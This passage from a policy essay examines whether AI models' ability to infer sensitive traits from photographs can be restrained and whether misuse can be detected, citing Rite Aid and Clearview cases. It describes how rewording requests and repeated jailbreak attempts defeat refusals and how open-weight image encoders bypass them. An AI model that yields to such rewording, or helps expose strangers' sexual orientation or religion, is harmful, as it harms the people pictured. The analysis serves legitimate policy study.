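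Illinois could close this gap by adding physiognomic AI to the practices that BIPA forbids, as Stark and Hutson propose. The 3,700 people would then have a claim that didn't depend on face geometry, and they could sue without waiting for a regulator. But the amendment would also apply BIPA's flat damages to inferences, which are much harder to define than a fingerprint. A provider whose model called a woman in a habit a nun could owe her $1,000. Legislators would therefore have to list the forbidden inferences, and they would probably have to leave out some that people make about each other every day.

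## Whether the ability can be restrained inside the model

If a state such as Illinois forbade general models to guess people's sexual orientation, developers would have to make their models comply. Supporters of regulating what models can infer assume that developers can do this without ruining the models. A developer can leave material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or try to remove an ability from a finished model. People can also alter their photographs before posting them.

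### Leaving material out of the training data

A model can name a stranger from her face alone only if its training linked that face to her name. Deleting names from captions would probably make a model worse at request D, which asks for the person's name.

OpenAI already does some filtering of this kind. In the system card (safety report) for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) says it filters training data to reduce personal information, but doesn't say how much this removes. It also mentions this step in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

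Guesses about traits are harder to prevent this way, because the model doesn't need any training data about the person. When GPT-4V linked the student's room to Wisconsin, it only had to recognise a football team's logo and know where the team plays. To prevent that guess, a developer would have to remove American football from the training data. Preventing guesses about religion would similarly mean removing material on crucifixes, which the model needs to help a tourist in a cathedral.

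Filtering would probably work better against stereotypes. A developer could search for captions that call strangers gay or criminal because of their looks, and delete them without losing much. But this would mostly prevent unreliable guesses.

### Training a model to refuse

To train a model to refuse, a developer collects requests it should decline, pairs each with the desired response and continues training on these pairs. In one example from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the request is a photograph of a person with a question about their personality type, and the desired response is a one-line apology.

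OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, to say whether two pictures show the same person, or to infer sensitive traits such as age and race. It also trained the model to refuse requests for "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that neither the picture nor the user's text justifies, such as which of two people is more dangerous. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone and 100 percent of requests for ungrounded inferences.

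OpenAI reports that it could steer GPT-4V's accuracy at identifying people to 0 percent, but the model still had the ability. A regulator who tested only the released model might have concluded that it couldn't recognise anyone. If a law set a maximum accuracy and counted refusals towards meeting it, the law would in practice regulate the model's answers rather than its capability.

Tömekçe and colleagues got very different results from the same model. GPT-4V refused 54.5 percent of their questions when they asked plainly and 1.2 percent after they reworded them, and its accuracy rose from 20.6 to 76.0 percent. Their questions were mostly about people who were not in the picture, unlike the ones OpenAI had tested.

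The refusals may also have targeted the wrong guesses. A model that refuses only ungrounded inferences, which are the most likely to be wrong, can still guess where someone lives from a football logo on the wall, because the logo is good evidence. Guesses based on good evidence are the most likely to expose someone.

In April 2025, OpenAI published separate scores for plain requests and for adversarial requests, which are written to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the scores as percentages, with the older o1 model for comparison.

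| Requests the model should refuse | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person, plain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Name a person, adversarial | 95 | 88 | 77 |
| Ungrounded inference, plain | 99 | 95 | 95 |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 92 | 81 | 82 |

These are good results for a single attempt, but a user can try again. If every adversarial attempt had the same chance and the attempts were independent, someone who made ten of them would get an ungrounded guess out of o4-mini with a probability of

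$$1 - 0.81^{10} \approx 0.88,$$

and out of o3 with a probability of about 0.57. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are rough. The man who asks about his colleague (request C) may well give up after one refusal. The campaign firm that wants to sort 100,000 photographs by politics (request E) can pay a programmer to find a wording that works and then reuse it.

Refusals have become more robust since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, much better than its predecessor. In one test, the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt in a series, which is the right standard for a persistent user. But OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so it is unclear how much of the improvement applies to questions about strangers. OpenAI also found Astra generally better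 than its predecessor at handling forbidden requests that combine text with images. The description of those tests doesn't mention naming people or guessing their traits, so the 2025 figures are more informative about requests C and D.

These published tests also change from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card says that the company dropped two of its image tests because other tests covered the same harms. A regulator that wanted to compare models over several years would need a fixed test of its own.

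Google's models declined to guess sexual orientation when Datta and colleagues asked, and Claude declines to name people. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify a man giving a speech in a YouTube video and told the user that it absolutely could not identify people from photographs. A model trained to refuse may give this answer whether or not it could produce the name. The post notes that Anthropic's usage policy bans facial recognition, but suggests that the ban is probably aimed at police and other institutions more than at individual users.

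OpenAI's rules for customers in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* repeat the AI Act's list of banned practices, so they don't cover a guess about someone based on a photo of their kitchen.

### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. It blocks some of the model's results without changing its ability. OpenAI ran one on GPT-4V that read any text in an image and scored it for harmful content, because a program that checks only typed text would miss a forbidden request written in a picture. Together with trained refusals, the filter reached OpenAI's target of refusing 100 percent of the forbidden requests in a test set of screenshots.

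A filter on requests can miss indirect questions, such as which holidays a family celebrates. A filter on answers can look for a statement about someone's religion no matter how the user phrased the question. But it would have to let the model say that a man's T-shirt reads "proud gay dad", or it would block accurate descriptions of what people have chosen to show.

In 2023 OpenAI tried a much blunter filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that GPT-4's image feature still described surroundings, but had stopped describing people and blurred their faces. Blurring removes the face whatever the user asks, which would satisfy critics such as Stark and Hutson who object to reading character from bodies. But the bookshelf, the street and the letter on the fridge remain visible, so most of the accurate guesses would still be possible.

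### Making a model forget

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose an ability. In a common version, the developer gathers examples of what the model should lose and examples of what it should keep, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $L$ measures how badly the model does on each set and $\lambda$ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The model is rewarded for staying good at one set of tasks and getting worse at the other.

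Unlearning might work for a list of names and faces, because a developer can specify exactly which facts to remove. Guesses about religion are harder, because the developer would have to put pictures of headscarves in the "forget" set for one question and in the "keep" set for another. Tsaprazlis and colleagues cite attempts to suppress guesses about sensitive traits through unlearning and similar training while keeping the model useful. Unlearning is a plausible area of research, but legislators shouldn't yet assume that it can remove the ability to infer sensitive traits from a general model.

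Training a model to avoid a subject can also have unwanted effects. Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked models whether various traits could be inferred from photographs, not what the traits were. The models tended to report more traits than people did. The one consistent exception was race or ethnicity, which they under-reported by about 25.5 percent. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid race, and that this also makes them less likely to notice when a photograph reveals it. If so, the training would weaken software meant to warn people about what their photographs reveal.

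### Photographs that resist questions

People can protect their pictures without any help from the developer. *Who Can See Through You?* describes a way to change a photograph so slightly that it looks nearly the same to a person but leads a model to answer "unknown" to private questions. Colour values in a digital picture run from 0 to 255, and the method changes each value by at most 6. Software tries small changes, measures their effect on the model and keeps adjusting, for up to 1,200 rounds. It minimises

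$$0.6\, L_{\text{private}} + 0.4\, L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

where the first term falls as the model becomes more likely to decline private questions, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to decline ordinary ones. Without the second term, a model might also refuse to say that the picture shows a dog, and a social network's tagging and recommendations would suffer.

The researchers tested the method on 522 photographs with 2,709 private and 4,149 ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three open models answered.

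| Model | Private, before | Private, after | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77 | 24 | 95 | 91 |
| InstructBLIP | 94 | 14 | 97 | 95 |
| Otter | 93 | 25 | 93 | 89 |

Covering or replacing the private parts of the picture was much less effective. The models still answered between 61 and 70 percent of private questions, and the pictures looked worse.

The protection is weaker than it appears in the table. The software adjusts each photograph using a sample of questions. On private questions outside that sample, InstructBLIP answered 32 percent and Otter answered 36 percent. The measure counts wrong answers as well as right ones.

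The most serious weakness is that the protection works only against the model it was made for. When the researchers showed the altered pictures to one of the other two models, it still answered between 66 and 93 percent of these private questions. Otter answered about 93 percent, as if the pictures were unaltered. Someone who posts a photograph can't know which model a stranger will use. All three models are also old. The stranger can save the picture and try again with next year's model, while the person who posted it can't change the saved copy. The method also does nothing for people in pictures that somebody else took.

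### What blind users asked for

The organisation Be My Eyes makes tools for blind people and connects them with sighted volunteers. In March 2023 it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photographs that blind people took with their phones. Nearly 200 people tested it at first. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day.

According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person gets this information just by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester called it "incredible" to get descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died.

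OpenAI was wary of analysing faces because of privacy, privacy laws and the risk of biased answers. It compromised by designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe faces and people without naming them. It hoped to find a way to let users identify people one day, and asked publicly whether blind users should get special consideration.

Special consideration for blind people would be a sensible policy, but a provider that switches on face descriptions for verified blind users must have a model that could describe faces for anyone. The exception is therefore possible under rules on who may get which answers, but not under a ban on the capability.

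Wrong descriptions are a particular risk for blind users. One tester reported that the model had very confidently listed a dish that wasn't on the menu. A sighted user can check the menu, but a blind user who hears that the man at the door looks about seventy has to rely on that description unless he switches to a volunteer, which the app allowed. This risk is a good reason for developers to make models flag uncertain descriptions, but a weak reason to make them refuse, since having no description is usually worse for the user.

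OpenAI's refusals seem to have narrowed since 2023. In 2025 it described training o3 and o4-mini to refuse to identify people or make ungrounded inferences, and it no longer listed sensitive traits such as age as a separate group. A blind user who asks what someone looks like (request A) can therefore probably expect a fuller answer than the early testers could. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. However, o3 refused every plain request to name a person in the 2025 tests, and Claude still refuses such requests too, so a blind person would have to ask someone else which of his friends has just walked in.

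### Why describing and guessing go together

Models learn to describe pictures largely from pictures paired with text that people wrote, and people rarely stick to what is visible. They write "newlyweds on the beach" when the picture shows only two people in formal clothes on a beach. A model that learns to predict such captions learns to infer as well as describe, and nothing in its training separates the two.

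Tömekçe and colleagues warn that it could be hard to train models to refuse to guess private facts without making them less useful, because models that understand images better are also better at guessing such facts.

Protecting privacy can require the same skill. Tömekçe and colleagues suggest that a model could find the details in a photograph that reveal private facts, so that image-editing software can hide them before the owner posts it. To warn a woman that the logo on her lanyard gives away her employer, the model must be able to work out who employs her. A capability ban would either prevent this protection or need an exception for when the photograph's owner asks for the inference, which again makes the rule depend on who is asking.

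A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a few recognisable kinds of answer fairly well, such as guesses about a stranger's sexual orientation, but it can't remove the model's ability to make those inferences. If a legislature required more, developers could comply only by making their models much worse at describing pictures.

### Models that have left the developer's hands

Restraints on a model weaken once its developer publishes the parameters. Filters are the easiest to remove because they are separate programs, and whoever downloads the model can choose not to run them. Trained refusals are part of the parameters, but further training can change those. Training the model again on what it lost can also reverse unlearning. Filtering the training data probably lasts longest, since the new owner would have to supply the missing material, but it does the least to prevent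 guesses based on general knowledge.

Open weights help in one respect, by giving software that protects photographs the access to parameters it needs to calculate how each change to a picture affects the model. But someone who wants to pry can use a different model.

Tömekçe and colleagues found that three of the five open models they tested had few safeguards to remove. One of the three was the most accurate open model, and it did better than Google's Gemini-Pro, which had safeguards. They conclude that even if commercial models had stronger safeguards, people could still make accurate guesses with open ones.

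The owner of an open model can also bypass its trained refusals by using the image encoder directly. Refusals affect the text that the language model writes, but the encoder still converts each image into numbers. Marshalkin extracted identity from such numbers with a small add-on, and Kosinski predicted political orientation from the output of an openly available face recognition algorithm. A campaign firm with labelled photographs could do something similar for whatever trait it wanted.

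After release, the developer has to rely mainly on its licence terms. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2, a family of models it released for download in 2024, forbids users to infer private or sensitive information about people, including their health and demographic details, unless they have the legal right to do so. The policy restricts how people use the model, and Meta can't see what they do with it on their own computers.

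## Whether harmful use can be detected and punished

A law on harmful use deters people only if someone is likely to notice the harm. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that people weigh the gain $g$ from an offence against the penalty $F$ multiplied by the probability $p$ of having to pay it, so a rule deters them only if

$$p\,F > g.$$

Suppose the campaign firm in request E, which sorts 100,000 profile photographs by presumed politics, earns 50,000 euros from the job and has a yearly turnover of 2 million. For small companies, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of its two limits, which here is 7 percent of turnover, or 140,000 euros. Even if the authorities always imposed the maximum, they would have to catch more than about 36 percent of such jobs to deter the firm.

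The man in request C, who asks whether a colleague is gay, has much less to fear. If exposing someone's sexual orientation were an offence with a fine of 5,000 euros, and the police found one offender in 10,000, his expected fine would be 50 cents.

### Who could notice

The man copies his colleague's picture from their employer's website, uploads it and reads the answer, all without the colleague present. The provider may keep a record of the conversation, but it doesn't know who is in the picture, so it couldn't warn the colleague without running face recognition on him. No business customer's staff are involved, and no regulator has a reason to look. If the man runs an open-weight model on his own laptop, the provider has no record either.

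Suppose he later sits on a promotion panel and votes against the colleague. The colleague learns he didn't get the job and may suspect prejudice, but he has no evidence that a chatbot was involved. If the truth comes out, it will most likely be because the man talks about it.

Request E leaves records at every step. Somebody commissions the work, collects the photographs and writes a program that sends them to the model. The provider bills the firm for 100,000 nearly identical questions. The answers go into a file with a political label next to each profile, which the firm loads into its messaging system. A programmer, an analyst, a manager and the client each know part of this, and any of them could tell a regulator or a journalist.

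The people in the photographs know the least about what the firm did. Each gets a political message, as most people do before an election, with no sign of why the firm chose her. The GDPR lets her ask any company what data it holds about her, but she has to know which company to ask. A regulator could demand the file, but without a tip it has no more reason to investigate this firm than any other.

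### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company and settled the case. The agency described this as its first action over alleged discrimination by automated decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

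According to the FTC, Rite Aid employees uploaded pictures of suspects to a watchlist that grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were blurry stills from security cameras or photos from staff phones. When the software matched a customer to one of them, staff got an alert. Most entries came with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, even though the vendor had disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy.

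During one five-day period the system produced over 900 alerts for a single photograph, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff followed innocent customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

Most of these failures were in how Rite Aid used the software. With better pictures, testing and trained staff, the same product would probably have led to far fewer false accusations, as supporters of regulating use would expect. The FTC also faulted Rite Aid for keeping no accurate records of what its alerts led to, so a company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had counted the mistakes.

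The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. Before using any automatic biometric surveillance in the future, it would need proof of accuracy, and it would have to shut the system down if it could not control the risks. It would have to put up clear signs, answer complaints in writing, and send written notice to everyone it added to the system or acted against. The announced terms include no fine.

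Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal its facial recognition system to customers or the media. Roush reports in *How Reuters investigated Rite Aid's use of facial recognition* (2020) that Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin heard about the system from sources, and that getting a customer's perspective was one of the challenges. Reuters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found facial recognition systems in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo.

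This misuse of AI should have been easier to discover than most. The cameras hung in shops open to the public, staff in hundreds of stores knew about them, and customers suffered the consequences in front of witnesses. The programme still ran for eight years. Misuse by an employer who runs applicants' photographs through a chatbot would probably be harder to detect, because the employer has no cameras on the wall and confronts nobody.

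The punishment also came late. When Rite Aid settled, it was already bankrupt and had stopped using the system three years earlier. It had closed all its stores by October 2025, as Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy* reports, while the five-year ban was still in force.

### Which customers Clearview cut off

In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview AI under BIPA. They settled two years later, and ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* sets out whom Clearview must refuse:

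- Private companies and individuals throughout the United States lose access permanently, apart from narrow exceptions that BIPA itself allows.
- State and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, lose access for five years, and so does every private entity in the state, even one that falls under those exceptions.
- Government employees lose access when they are not acting in their official capacity.

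Clearview also agreed to end free trial accounts for individual police officers whose employers didn't know about them, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*. Illinois residents can keep their faces out of the search results, but they must first send Clearview a photograph. The company agreed to delete its old face templates, though it may make new ones whenever a BIPA exemption covers its work, and it maintained that one already did.

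The court signed the settlement order in May 2022, so its five-year ban on access for Illinois agencies ends in May 2027. Federal agencies kept their access to Clearview, even inside Illinois, as did police in other states. Clearview's chief executive called the settlement an achievement for its customers, according to Business Wire. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection signed up for access to more than 60 billion images, following a $9.2 million contract with the immigration agency ICE, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026).

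The settlement shows that a provider who controls the accounts can stop a whole group of customers at once, which no prosecutor could do case by case. But Clearview mainly limited who may search, and put few limits on what they may search for. When a customer opens an account, a provider can check whether it is a police force but not what it intends to do, because a campaign firm can describe itself as a design agency. A provider of a general model also has far more customers than Clearview, many of them private individuals, so cutting off certain professions would achieve much less.

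Only Clearview and the groups that sued can go to court to enforce the agreement, so a person whose face is in the database has to rely on the ACLU to discover a breach.

European authorities have fined Clearview AI about 100 million euros since 2021, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, and the privacy group noyb says it has paid none of the fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 against the company and its managers. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but the case was still unresolved in December 2025, when a tribunal let the company take it to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper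 Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

Clearview's conduct was widely known, but fines against it were hard to collect. Fines are much easier to collect from the large chatbot providers because they have offices and paying customers in Europe. A small foreign firm running an open-weight model would be as hard to collect from as Clearview.

### No known penalty for guesses by a general model

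No court or regulator appears to have penalised anyone in 2025 or 2026 for inferring sensitive traits with a general model. There could be little-known cases, since a small fine against a local firm might not have made international news.

In the nearest known case, the Cologne Regional Court in Germany ruled on September 17, 2026 against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI, which runs on ChatGPT. Users had to accept a notice that Snap could use what they told the chatbot to personalise the service, including the ads. According to Föhlisch in *LG Köln*, the court held that Snap may not process sensitive data without explicit consent, even if users volunteer it. Snap now risks up to 250,000 euros for each further breach (Rijo, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, 2026).

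That case concerned what Snap did with facts that users typed in about themselves, so the model didn't have to infer anything from a photograph. The practice was also unusually easy to discover, because Snap had announced it in its own notice. Even so, the judgment came almost three years after the consumer federation's warning letter, which Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, dates to October 24, 2023.

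The absence of penalties could mean that few people misuse general models in this way, or that the misuse stays hidden. Authorities also began enforcing the AI Act's bans only in August. Secrecy probably explains much of the absence, since nobody can sample private chats as researchers sampled Grok's public images. So neither supporters nor opponents of rules on use can say how common this misuse is.

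### Lawsuits, audits, logs and notices

People can sue only over what they know about. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years that involved face recognition. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows that something has gone wrong and has a lawyer who can ask why. Prosecutions can also bring face searches to light. Pofahl's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos* (August 2026) describes court filings about how federal agents in Minnesota compiled files of protesters' pictures. According to ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI*, one filing also described Clearview searches that returned the wrong people. Someone who gets a targeted message, or no reply to a job application, has no such proceedings to learn from.

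Regulators can inspect an industry without waiting for a victim, as Digitaliseringsstyrelsen did with telemarketing in Denmark. An inspector who asked the campaign firm for its files would probably find the labels within a day. The difficulty is choosing the right firm. Authorities also have few staff. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

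Investigators can also detect discrimination without knowing what software a company uses. They could send a large letting agency 500 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant wears a headscarf in the photograph. If the agency offered viewings to 30 percent of applicants without a headscarf and 20 percent of those with one, the gap would be about 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. With a small landlord and 20 pairs, the same rates would mean six viewings against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method therefore works on large companies that make many similar decisions, but it can't detect people using a model out of private curiosity or for political targeting.

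Logs give inspectors evidence of how a system was used. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027, will require automatic logs that companies must generally keep for at least six months. That duty does not cover a general model that nobody offers for a high-risk use. A legislature that wanted to catch the campaign firm would need records from both the firm and the provider. The firm knows why it asked the questions but has a reason to delete the evidence, and it cannot delete the provider's copy.

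If companies had to tell people that a system is categorising them, those people could report harmful use. Rite Aid's customers would have known about the watchlist years earlier if the company had written to everyone on it. The AI Act already requires the shop in request B to tell customers that it estimates their age. The GDPR generally requires a company to tell people when it gets their personal data from another source, so the campaign firm should already be writing to its 100,000 strangers.

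A firm that knowingly breaks the law is unlikely to send notices. But a missing notice is much easier to prove than a discriminatory motive, because the regulator only has to show that the firm sorted people and wrote to none of them. A letter telling a man that a company has classified him as gay could expose him if someone else opens it, so it would be safer to say that the company has made guesses about him and explain how he can see them. A notice wouldn't work for request C, because the provider doesn't know whom to write to and the man who made the request won't tell his colleague.

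### The risk of keeping logs

Logging creates a privacy problem. A complete log of image requests would contain photographs of strangers, questions about their religion or sexual orientation, and the model's answers. A thief could use it for blackmail. A government that punishes homosexuality could demand the log and use it to list people whom users had suspected of being gay. The log would also record much of the daily lives of blind users, who photograph whatever they want described.

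OpenAI pays contractors to read users' stored conversations, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The company can tell its users about this, but it can't tell the strangers in their photographs.

A legal duty to keep every conversation would apply to providers that now delete conversations quickly, and would stop them from offering customers a service that stores nothing. Supporters of logging can reply that the duty would add little risk because providers already keep many conversations for their own purposes, but that reply is weak because it doesn't hold for these providers.

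A better reply is for the provider to record less. When an account asked for a sensitive trait of a person, software could log the account, the date and the type of question, add the person to a running count and discard the picture. The provider would start storing the requests themselves only after the account's count passed a threshold. With a threshold of 200 people, it would lose the content of the campaign firm's first 200 requests but could preserve the other 99,800 as evidence.

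For the man in request C, the counter would record one request but not the picture or the question, so nobody could prove what he asked without a full log. If 10 of every 1,000 requests about people were misuses, a full log would store 99 innocent requests for each harmful one, and the colleague would still have to find out that there was something to look for.
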